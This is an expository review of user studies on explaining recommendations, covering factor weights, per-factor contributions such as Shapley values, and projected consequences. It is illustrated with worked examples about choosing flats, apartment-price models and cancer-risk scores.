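# What user studies find about explaining recommendations by weights, factor contributions and projected consequences

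## One recommendation, explained in three ways

A recommender system ranks options for a person, such as flats, recipes or treatment plans, and recommends one. Many of these systems judge every option on several factors, combine the judgements into a single score and recommend the option with the highest score. An explanation displayed next to the recommendation is meant to show the person why that option ranked first, and may also help them notice when it shouldn't have. The designer can display how heavily the system weighs each factor, how much each factor added to the option's score, or what the person should expect after choosing the option. These displays draw on different parts of the same calculation, so they let people check different things.

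### The calculation behind the score

The simplest scoring rule is a weighted sum. Each factor has a weight, meaning how much it counts, which is the same for every option; the weights add up to 1. Each option has a factor value on each factor, meaning how well it does there on a common scale from 0 to 1. For an option *a* and *n* factors,

score(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

where *w* is a weight and *x* a factor value. Each product of a weight and a factor value is a contribution, the amount that the factor adds to that option's score.

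Euros and minutes must first be converted to the common scale. *DCZNMaker* (Kline, 2024), which describes a free web tool for this sort of analysis, sets a minimum and a maximum for each factor and measures how far along that range an option lies. Where less is better, as with rent, the factor value is 1 − (x − min)/(max − min), where x is the option's figure.

Suppose a system compares two flats on rent, commute and quiet. It scores rent from 1 at 650 euros a month to 0 at 1,150, and commute from 1 at 5 minutes to 0 at 55.

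| | Rent | Commute | Quiet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Flat A, factor value | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| Flat B, factor value | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Flat A, contribution | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Flat B, contribution | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| A minus B | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Flat A, projection | 950 euros a month | 10 minutes | | |
| Flat B, projection | 800 euros a month | 35 minutes | | |

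The system recommends flat A.

A weights-only explanation consists of only the top row. Flat A wins even though it has the higher rent and rent counts for half the score. Someone who sees only the weights would reasonably guess that the cheaper flat won.

A contribution explanation shows the products, often as bars, and sometimes the differences between two options. (Reward decomposition, a counterpart for learning agents, splits the future reward an agent expects from an action by type of reward.) Here the differences show that rent and commute cancel exactly, so quiet, the factor with the smallest weight, decides the choice. *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) gives a similar example, a choice of car in which fuel efficiency has the largest weight, 0.4. The Honda beats the BMW on efficiency and price, but the BMW wins by 0.95 to 0.89 because it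 gains 0.07 on safety and 0.03 on comfort. Their method compares the winner with the runner-up and keeps only the few factors needed to decide between them.

A projected consequence is a statement or picture of what a person can expect if they choose an option. In *Concentrating on the Impact*, Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023) define a consequence-based explanation as one that stresses how a choice affects the individual and leaves out the factors that led to it. In an example about a flat, they warn that the user's children will have to share bedrooms. They used rules to build such sentences from the flat's features and what the user had entered about themselves, so a consequence can be close to a restated feature, as with "950 euros a month". A 10-minute commute is more of a forecast, since it depends on where the person works and how they travel.

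The projections in the table leave out quiet, even though it decided the recommendation. A value of 0.8 has no natural unit, so without noise measurements the system has no obvious way to express it as a consequence. A reader sees a fair trade of 150 euros against 25 minutes and can't tell why the system chose one option over the other.

### Ways for the recommendation to be wrong

Now suppose the system has the wrong address for the person's office, and flat A's real commute is 40 minutes. The factor value should be 0.3 instead of 0.9, which cuts the contribution from 0.27 to 0.09 and flat A's score to 0.45, so flat B should have won. The projection shows a 10-minute commute, which the person can recognise as false because they have made the journey. The contributions show that the mistake matters, since the commute supplies 0.27 of flat A's score and flat A leads by only 0.06. On their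 own, they would be a poor way to find the mistake, because few people know what length of commute a contribution of 0.27 represents. The weight table looks the same whether the commute is 10 minutes or 40.

In another version the system has every fact right and the person simply wants something else. Their own weights would be 0.7 for rent, 0.2 for commute and 0.1 for quiet, and with those flat B wins by 0.62 to 0.54. Only the weights expose this disagreement. A contribution of 0.20 for rent could be a weight of 0.5 on a value of 0.4, or a weight of 0.25 on a value of 0.8, and a reader who sees only the product can't tell which. The projections are more useful here than they might seem, because a person who cares a lot about money can look at 800 euros against 950 and pick flat B without ever learning how the system weighs rent. They would reach the right flat, but they wouldn't know why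 the system had steered them elsewhere, or that it will do so again next week. The weight table has a gap of its own. It reveals that the system counts rent for less than the person would, but without the factor values nobody can work out whether that changes the winner. (It needn't take much. If rent's weight rises to about 0.58, and commute and quiet keep their three-to-two ratio, the flats tie.)

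Another problem is that the choice of scale can change the recommendation. If the rent scale runs from 700 to 1,000 euros, with the same weights and flats, the gap of 150 euros is half the scale. This puts flat A 0.25 behind on rent instead of 0.15, and flat B wins by 0.04. Readers therefore need to know the range of rents to interpret a weight of 0.5 on rent.

Arithmetic errors also happen, and Kline's paper contains one in an example about choosing a university programme. It gives Program A a score of 0.6667 and recommends it, but the four contributions printed beside that score (0.2, 0.12, 0.225 and 0.1) add up to 0.645. With the paper's weights and factor values, Program C scores 0.6475 and should have been recommended. A reader can catch the error by adding up the contributions, but not from the weights alone or from a description of student life at Program A.

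This analysis covers only the information each format shows. People may not read the weight table, may not remember their commute, or may see a wrong number and assume the system is right. Experiments are needed to test whether people catch the errors that each format lets them catch.

### Projections and counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are another format, similar to projections but distinct from them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned a certain score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned a different score if only those inputs had been different. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000.

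One counterfactual for the flats is that if flat A's commute had been longer than 20 minutes, the system would have recommended flat B. (At 20 minutes the factor value is 0.7 and the scores tie.) This is true of the system even if the real commute is 40 minutes and the 10 on file is a mistake. Wachter and colleagues stress that such statements describe how the system represents the world, which need not match reality, and that making them requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, add that this makes counterfactuals comparatively easy to produce, since anybody with access to the system can change an input and watch the output. A projection, by contrast, is a claim about the world, so it can turn out false after the person has moved in.

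The two can work together. Somebody who learns that the recommendation flips at 20 minutes, and knows the journey takes 40, has enough information to reject it. But a system can usually offer several counterfactuals and has to choose among them. Adding 60 euros to flat A's rent would produce the same tie as adding ten minutes of travel, and it is unclear which change is smaller. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a central difficulty, because factors on different numerical scales can rarely be compared directly.

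Fernández-Loría and colleagues also use counterfactuals to criticise what they call importance weights. These are called contributions above because they split up a single prediction, such as the 2.5 percentage points that the size of a loan adds to one applicant's estimated risk of default. The researchers object that a refused applicant who learns that income and loan size mattered most still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough, or both, or neither. That seems right when a contribution chart shows a single option and no threshold. The objection is much weaker when the chart also shows the runner-up and the score is a plain sum, since the reader can see that flat A leads by 0.06 and that losing more than that would reverse the result.

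### How a review of 217 studies sorted explanations

Nunes and Jannach (2020) made the most systematic attempt to classify what explanations contain, in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*. They searched four digital libraries in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217, which covered recommender systems, decision support and the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. They labelled the content of each explanation, which gave 17 labels in four groups: the user's preferences and inputs, the system's process of inference, background information, and the options with their features.

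The three formats don't fit this scheme equally well. Weights fall under "feature importance analysis", which covers explanations that justify the advice by the relative importance of features, for instance by showing that different weights would have selected another option. Such explanations go beyond a bare table of weights. Contributions have no label of their own. The closest labels are "decisive features", meaning the features that were key to the decision, and "pros and cons", neither of which requires numbers.

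Projected consequences have no label, partly because Nunes and Jannach left out studies that explain the results of mathematical simulations, where one would expect to find many forecasts. The idea also seems to have reached recommender systems late. Lubos and colleagues presented it as new to the field when they proposed it in 2023, and pointed to earlier uses in tornado warnings, financial planning and the explanation of learning agents.

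According to the review, most of the user studies it covers compared very different explanations. These often differed in many respects at once, so nobody could tell which difference had produced the result. A comparison of formats for the flats could easily have the same problem. If one group saw a three-number weight table and another saw two sentences about flat A's rent and commute, the explanations would differ in content, length, medium and use of numbers. If the sentences also mentioned flat B, only the group reading them could compare the options.

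Nunes and Jannach list nine purposes an explanation may serve, including scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong) and debugging (letting users find defects). None of the user studies whose conclusions they analysed focused on either purpose. As of 2016, then, this literature had a good deal of research on whether explanations please or persuade people, but very little on checking, which means using an explanation to judge whether a particular recommendation is right.

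### What the studies measure

Questionnaires were the most common instrument in the studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed. Later experiments use a wider set of measures, and the same word sometimes has different meanings in different papers.

Researchers can measure understanding by asking people how well they understand or by testing them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes factual questions, questions that ask people to predict what the system will do, and questions they must answer in their own words. It cautions that multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they couldn't have produced.

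Predicting the system, also called forward simulation, is a purer form of the most common of these tests. For the flats, a researcher would describe a flat C and ask participants whether the system would rank it above A. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from its explanations, using an artificial task designed so that background knowledge would not help. This matters because someone who knows the housing market may predict well without learning anything from the explanation.

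Catching errors means rejecting wrong recommendations, while accepting them is overreliance. The rejection rate alone does not show how well people judge recommendations, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025; XAI means explainable AI) therefore measures reliance and appropriate reliance separately, as well as accuracy when a person's first choice differed from the system's advice. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tests whether people can identify the areas where a model is weak, separately from their task performance and their understanding of the model.

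Time is the number of seconds a person takes to decide. Workload is the effort the task demands, usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six subscales, including mental demand and frustration. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the index with a seven-point scale and also counted how often people succeeded. Satisfaction is a rating of the explanation or the system. Preference is a choice between formats, so people must see more than one.

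These measures need not agree. A person who has learned the flat formula perfectly can correctly predict that the system will recommend flat A, and so score full marks on forward simulation, even though the office address is still wrong. Decision time is also ambiguous, because a quick decision may mean that the explanation was clear or that the person didn't read it.

The disagreement also appears in data. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best ages at which to start drawing US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, one group read an informative explanation (this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to raise the monthly payment), one read an empty explanation (in effect, the best age is the best age), and one read none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for the informative explanations,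 3.05 for the empty ones and 2.87 for none. The informative group clearly did better than the empty group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was less certain, because it was significant for the bonus money people earned for accuracy but not for the error itself. Satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent for the informative and empty explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so measuring satisfaction alone would not have revealed the difference in test performance.

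Lubos and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar split for projections. Among people choosing recipes, the two versions of the consequence-based explanation got average satisfaction ratings of 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for a list of the recipe's features. For helping people understand why the system had made the recommendation, the two versions got 3.6 and 3.7, compared with 4.0 for the list. With 63 people divided among three explanations, differences this small could easily be noise, though their direction is what one would expect from a format that leaves out the system's reasons.

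Shymanski and colleagues summarize *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) as arguing that neither people's ratings nor their understanding of how a system works is a good predictor of how well they and the system make decisions together, and that researchers should measure those joint decisions directly.

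## Explanations that show only weights

A weights-only explanation is usually the shortest of the formats. For the two flats, it would be a list of three numbers. A system that adds up weighted factors already has the weights it needs to produce one. How much a reader can learn from the weights depends on where they came from, and charts that look identical can show weights from very different sources.

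### Where the numbers come from

Sometimes users set the weights themselves, for example by moving sliders. The chart then shows them the weights they chose, which helps them spot a slip but gives them no new information. In other systems a designer sets the weights, and the chart reflects the designer's judgement of what should count. A user may disagree with a designer's weight of 0.5 on rent, but nobody can show that it is false.

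Weights can also come from data. A regression takes past cases with known outcomes and finds the coefficients, which are its weights, that bring its predictions closest to those outcomes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one to predict apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York from sales between 2013 and 2015. Their simplest version, with rounded coefficients, was

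price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The predicted price rises by $350,000 when an apartment has one more bathroom and the same floor area. This coefficient describes a pattern in past sales, not someone's judgment of what a bathroom should be worth. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether one agrees with it, though one can ask whether the pattern holds for the apartment in question.

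Many models have no single coefficient for each factor. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a factor may come up in one branch but not in another. Designers can still calculate an overall importance for each factor. Xuan, Small and colleagues did this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) for a tree that predicted people's risk of a chronic disease. They used Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. When a question about glucose splits a mixed group of patients into two groups that are more uniformly high-risk or low-risk, glucose gets credit for the improvement, and its importance is its total credit over the training data. Their other model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. For that model, they used the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign. They scaled each model's results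 to add up to 1 and drew them as bars.

Both models had access to the same seven medical measurements. The regression used all seven and reached 81% accuracy, while the tree used only three and reached 77%. An importance chart for the tree therefore gives four measurements zero importance, even though the regression uses them. Such a chart describes only one model, so reading it as a list of what causes the disease is a mistake.

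### Why the largest weight may not matter most

In the price formula, the coefficient for bathrooms is 350 times the coefficient for size, but only because the formula measures size in single square feet. If it used hundreds of square feet, the size coefficient would be $100,000 and every prediction would stay the same. The ten ordinary apartments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team used as test cases had one or two bathrooms and between 532 and 1,530 square feet. Across those apartments, differences in bathrooms change the predicted price by up to $350,000, and differences in size change it by up to $998,000.

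Converting the coefficients to shares of 100% makes the problem worse because it hides the units. Bathrooms would get 99.7% and size 0.3%. Multiplying each coefficient by the range of its factor first gives 26% for bathrooms and 74% for size, which is much closer to how the formula behaves. But these shares depend on which apartments are on the list. Adding one 4,000-square-foot penthouse would raise the share for size to 91% without changing the formula.

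This problem is more serious for weights that a person sets by hand. Regression coefficients adjust to a change of unit, so only the chart looks different. A hand-set weight stays the same when somebody changes the scale, so the recommendation itself can change, as it did when the rent scale for the flats became narrower.

A factor with a large weight may also do nothing to distinguish the options. Seven of the ten ordinary apartments had one bathroom, so the bathroom term adds the same $350,000 to each of them. Their predicted prices range from $622,000 to $1,340,000 entirely because of size. A list of weights can't show this, because it depends on which options are being compared. The problem is probably common, because people often filter options before they compare them. Someone who searches only for flats between 800 and 850 euros has already removed most of the difference in rent, however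 heavily the system weights rent.

Correlated factors, meaning factors that tend to rise and fall together, cause a different difficulty. Suppose every apartment in the sales data had exactly two more rooms than bedrooms. These three formulas would then give identical prices for all of them:

- $100,000 × bedrooms
- $100,000 × rooms − $200,000
- $200,000 × bedrooms − $100,000 × rooms + $200,000

A reader of the first formula would conclude that the total number of rooms is irrelevant, a reader of the second that the number of bedrooms is, and a reader of the third that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper. All three formulas fit the data equally well. Real factors rarely overlap this perfectly, so a regression does produce one split, but a small change in the data can shift much of the weight from one factor to the other. For an apartment that breaks the pattern, with two bedrooms and only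 three rooms, the formulas give different prices of $200,000, $100,000 and $300,000.

Something similar happened in the eight-factor version of the price model, which has a negative weight on total rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to the correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, and suspect that some participants found it confusing or took it for a mistake. The eight-factor and two-factor models also show how little a list of weights may reveal about what a model does. They gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for each of the ten ordinary apartments, although one list contains six factors that the other lacks. (The researchers had arranged this. They kept the two original coefficients and fitted the other six around them.)

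When weights are set by hand, overlapping factors are counted twice. If a designer gives a weight of 0.3 to commute and 0.2 to distance from the centre, location makes up half the score for someone who works in the centre, but no single row of the chart shows this.

### How people read an importance chart

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of the logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of the decision tree. Each person worked through an importance chart and three other kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and patient. According to the chart's caption, a higher value meant a more important factor overall.

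For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, such as that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important. The other was about something it didn't show, such as that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. Bars without plus or minus signs don't show whether the risk would rise or fall, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

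On the first kind of statement, 68% of participants answered correctly with the importance chart, compared with 53% with counterfactual explanations and 85% with a picture of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements. Xuan and colleagues compare the result with an earlier study of university admissions, in which revealing an algorithm's workings improved people's understanding of it. On the second kind, only 39% recognised that the information was missing from the counterfactuals, and significantly fewer recognised this for the importance chart. Those who misread the importance chart were more confident in their answer than those who saw its limits. Participants found the chart comparatively easy to understand, so a designer who relied on that rating would have missed these misreadings.

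The experiment may exaggerate how often people misread these charts. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of each person's eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average, perhaps partly because it felt like giving up. Many people also know that a high BMI is bad for health, and may have relied on that knowledge instead of the chart. However, people who read an importance chart at home will have the same knowledge.

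The chart caused part of the problem. Every coefficient in the logistic regression had a sign, but the researchers removed the signs, as is common when presenting importance. Bars pointing left or right would have shown whether BMI and insulin raised or lowered the risk. The tree has no such easy fix, because a factor can raise the risk in one branch and lower it in another.

Showing more of the model didn't obviously help. Another explanation was the model itself, which for the regression meant its equation and a table of signed coefficients. Across the two models, people judged the first kind of statement about this explanation correctly 50% of the time. The statements differed between explanations, so the gap between 50% and 68% is only a rough guide, but it doesn't support the idea that a complete table of weights is easier to use than a simplified chart.

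### Apartment prices with the coefficients visible

People who misread a chart in a quiz may still make good decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied people's decisions in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups also had a model, which used either two of the facts or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Its predictions for the ordinary apartments were the same in all four groups. A fifth group had no model.

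People who saw the coefficients had more than a weights-only explanation, because they also had the apartment's values and instructions for multiplying and adding, so they could have worked out every contribution. A bare list of weights would give people less to check with but also less to read, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse with it.

Participants first practiced on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

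Seeing a model's coefficients helped people predict its output only when there were two of them. The group that saw two coefficients made clearly the closest guesses, while the group that saw eight did worse than even the groups whose coefficients were hidden. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but the second experiment produced the same result.

People did not follow the model more closely when they could see how it worked. The estimates of the group with two visible coefficients were about as far from the model's predictions as those of the group with eight hidden ones. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model would have improved people's estimates of ordinary apartments, because its predictions were more accurate than their own. Participants with two visible coefficients did report more confidence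 in the predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in confidence in the second experiment.

The last two apartments were used to test whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-factor formula prices it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and the groups with visible coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than the groups with hidden ones. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but those with visible coefficients estimated the price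 less accurately.

The pattern was the same when a second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, in case unfamiliar prices had caused the result.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

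weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The score is 1 for someone who adopts the prediction and 0.5 for someone who averages it with their own estimate. It did not differ significantly between the group with two visible coefficients and the group with eight hidden ones. Visible coefficients also did no detectable harm on the unusual apartments this time.

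Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. The numbers might distract people from the apartment itself. Or people in the earlier experiments might have anchored on the guess of the model's prediction that they had just written down. That guess was too high if they had simulated the model well. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-factor model, dropped the guessing step. Half the participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the coefficients again did worse, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between people who could see the coefficients and those who couldn't was no longer significant.

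That fits the idea of distraction, but the message told people exactly where to look, so it would have helped anyone who had missed the oddity for any reason. People who understood the formula may also have found its answer more convincing. Whatever the cause, the practical finding is fairly solid for this task. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, and asking them to form their own view first or pointing out the odd case seemed to remove the harm. It is less clear whether this holds for other models or for professionals.

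### Doctors and a cancer-risk score

General practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom can use algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of cancer. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*) gave 157 GPs descriptions of 20 patients with possible symptoms of colorectal cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient, then saw an algorithm's risk score and could revise their answers. Their inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, and they reversed their referral decision 3% of the time. They saw no chart of weights, so these figures give an idea of how doctors respond to a score alone.

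In *Risk prediction algorithms and clinical judgment* (2023), Pálfi, Arora, Prociuk and Kostopoulou showed GPs a chart of the relative weights of the patient's features, based on the coefficients of a regression tool called QCancer. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* that the chart improved neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their uptake of its advice. Rago and colleagues suspect that the GPs found the chart hard to understand.

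This chart may not count as a weights-only explanation. Rago and colleagues describe it as showing weights "for each prediction", so it may have changed from patient to patient, as a contribution chart would. The distinction often matters little for a tool like QCancer. Its version for gastro-oesophageal cancer has 15 inputs, and 11 of them are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has difficulty swallowing. If a model codes yes as 1 and no as 0, each symptom the patient has contributes exactly its weight, and the others contribute nothing. A chart of coefficients for the patient's symptoms is then also a chart of those symptoms' contributions. Weights and contributions differ for inputs such as age and BMI, where the contribution also depends on the size of the number. The result therefore counts against charts of regression coefficients in general, but it can't show that contributions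 would have worked better.

Rago and colleagues followed up on the suspicion about comprehension with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, using two methods that calculate contributions. Most participants could name the most important factor in the charts and texts they saw. When they had to choose which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant, only the medical students reliably did better than guessing, and only for the simpler method. Experienced GPs may do better than students, but they too could plausibly see which bar was longest without knowing what its length meant.

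### The case for showing weights

An advantage of weights is that people can learn them once and apply them to new cases. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of new apartments before seeing the model's predictions. They found that people who had seen two coefficients on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to those predictions. The researchers think these participants had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and had started to use them on their own.

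Weights can also reveal a fault before a case arises in which it matters. The researchers designed their three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Seeing the same coefficients made participants worse at catching this mistake. The participants were estimating prices one apartment at a time, while the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the formula and knew how to use it. This suggests that a list of weights is more useful to someone auditing a system than to someone making a decision.

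An auditor may also want to know whether a system uses a factor it shouldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of race in court decisions. A large weight on a forbidden factor would be good evidence of a problem, but a weight of zero is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a correlated factor, such as a person's neighbourhood, can have the same effect.

The main argument for showing weights, though, is that people can compare the system's priorities with their own, and the experiments above hardly test this. Participants answered questions about sale prices, cancer risk and the meaning of a chart, which are matters of fact that don't depend on anyone's priorities. Someone choosing a flat, by contrast, may care more about rent than the system's weights reflect, and be right to reject its advice. A suitable experiment would give the system weights that differ from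 participants' priorities and count how many participants notice and choose differently.

Adjustable weights would make the comparison easier. A user who thinks rent deserves 0.7 could move the slider and see whether another flat ranks first, which they can't learn from a fixed list of weights. Participants in the apartment and disease studies could look at the weights but not change them, so those studies didn't test how well this works. Sliders also don't solve the problem of scale, since the user still has to know what range of rents the 0.7 applies to.

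## Explanations that show what each factor adds to the score

Contributions avoid some of the problems with scales, because a reader can see that rent adds 0.20 to flat A's score without knowing the range of rents. They are easy to compute in a weighted sum, but other models need more complex methods, which can give different contributions for the same prediction. Even in a weighted sum, the designer has to choose the starting point from which contributions are measured.

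### What the bars measure from

The contributions of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 compare flat A with an imaginary flat whose factor values are all 0. Many charts start from an average instead. The average of flats A and B has factor values of 0.55 for rent, 0.65 for commute and 0.65 for quiet, and a score of 0.60. Each contribution is then the weight times flat A's factor value minus the average value for that factor. Rent gives 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.55) = −0.075, commute gives +0.075 and quiet gives +0.03. Adding these to 0.60 gives the same score as before, 0.63.

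So rent adds 0.20 in one chart and subtracts 0.075 in the other. Both charts are correct, but someone who doesn't know the starting point could easily misread either. The differences between A and B are the same in both, which is a good reason to show differences when a person is choosing between two options.

A waterfall plot shows the starting point, which is the average prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes each bar as beginning where the previous one ended, so the bars lead from that average to the prediction for one case.

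### When factors depend on each other

A weighted sum assumes that a factor is worth the same whatever else is true of the flat. Models that learn from data often drop this assumption. Suppose a system has learned that people value a balcony mainly where it is quiet enough to sit outside:

| Balcony | Quiet street | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

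One way to measure a factor's contribution to the score of 0.70 is to reset that factor to its baseline value, here "no", and record how far the score drops. Without the balcony the score falls to 0.50, so the balcony contributes 0.20. Without the quiet street it falls to 0.45, so the quiet street contributes 0.25. These contributions add up to 0.45, although the two factors together raised the score by only 0.30. Removing either factor also removes the bonus for having both, so the method counts that bonus twice.

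Shapley values avoid the double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who cooperate. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. The balcony adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. Quiet adds 0.10 or 0.25, so its value is 0.175, and the two values sum to exactly 0.30.

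*midr* (2025), a paper on software for interpreting models, gives the general definition. For factor *j* in a set *D* of *d* factors,

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of factors that leaves out *j*, and f(S) is the score when only the factors in *S* count. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. With two factors, both fractions are one half. With 15 factors there are 32,768 combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values. The best-known program is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

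The first method can also give a factor a smaller contribution than its Shapley value. Suppose being near a metro station or a tram stop raises a flat's score by 0.20, and being near both adds nothing more. For a flat near both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the first method gives each a contribution of zero, while each has a Shapley value of 0.10. Both results are correct, because the first method measures what would happen if one factor changed and the second divides the total among the factors.

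The gap can be very large. Rago and colleagues used both methods on QCancer, the cancer-risk tool from the previous section, and measured contributions relative to a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker with a BMI of 25. One of their invented patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, and QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Removing one factor at a time gives 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking, 11.3 for loss of appetite and −2.2 for BMI. These add up to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk. Her risk would be 1.1% if she could swallow normally and 3.2% if she were 40, so the method attributes almost all of the risk to each of these two factors.

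Shapley values would add up correctly, but two systems that combine the factors differently can produce the same values. For example, a second system might start from 0.40 and always add 0.125 for a balcony and 0.175 for a quiet street. It would give the same flat the same score of 0.70 and the same Shapley bars as the first system. If the street turned out to be noisy, the flat would drop to 0.525 in the second system and still beat a runner-up with 0.50, but in the first it would drop to 0.45 and lose. A reader who has only the bars can't tell which will happen. Any other formula for dividing the score has the same problem, because one number per factor can't describe how the factors combine.

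### What people take from the charts

Rago and colleagues studied whether the explanation method or its presentation matters more to readers. They showed Shapley values as a chart, and the removal figures either as a chart or as sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)". Each participant saw Shapley charts for two patients and removal figures in one of the two formats for two others. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

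Members of the public rated the sentences 6.55 for understanding on average, and the Shapley charts 5.62. They rated the removal charts no higher than the Shapley charts, which suggests that they liked having sentences more than they liked the simpler method. The medical students also rated the sentences above the Shapley charts, by 6.73 to 6.18. They rated the removal charts about as highly as the sentences, but the removal charts' advantage over the Shapley charts was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

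The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of its presentation, because no participant saw Shapley values explained in sentences. The researchers had found no way to put the values into words that was both accurate and easy to follow, so a designer who wants to explain a model in plain sentences will probably have to use a simpler method.

Although the removal figures got higher ratings, participants did not do significantly better with them than with the Shapley values on the definition test from the previous section. One of the wrong definitions was that a percentage is the portion of the risk associated with that factor. That can't be true of figures that add up to 108 points when the whole risk is 31.9%, though it is a natural way to read such a chart. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) also found that people strongly preferred an explanation combining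 a SHAP chart with text, but it too relied on people's own ratings of how understandable the explanations were.

If readers need a chart, a plain one seems to be enough. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three charts of the same Shapley values: an ordinary bar chart, a waterfall plot, and a force plot, which lines up the positive and negative contributions on either side of the prediction. The 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw two of the charts, for two houses whose prices a model had predicted from 12 factors, and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which factors mattered most, whether a factor had raised or lowered the price, and what several factors did together.

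People did worst with the force plot. On the basic questions, their odds of answering correctly were about half what they were with the bar chart. The waterfall plot should have helped with questions about combined effects, since it shows how the contributions add up, but people who saw it first did no better than people who saw the bar chart first. People did slightly better with it when they saw it second, perhaps because they had learned from the first chart. In a follow-up with 279 new participants, improved designs, including a waterfall plot that people could read from top to bottom, made little difference. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts. They had no group without a chart and didn't ask anyone to judge a price, so their results show which chart is easiest to read, not whether any of them improves decisions.

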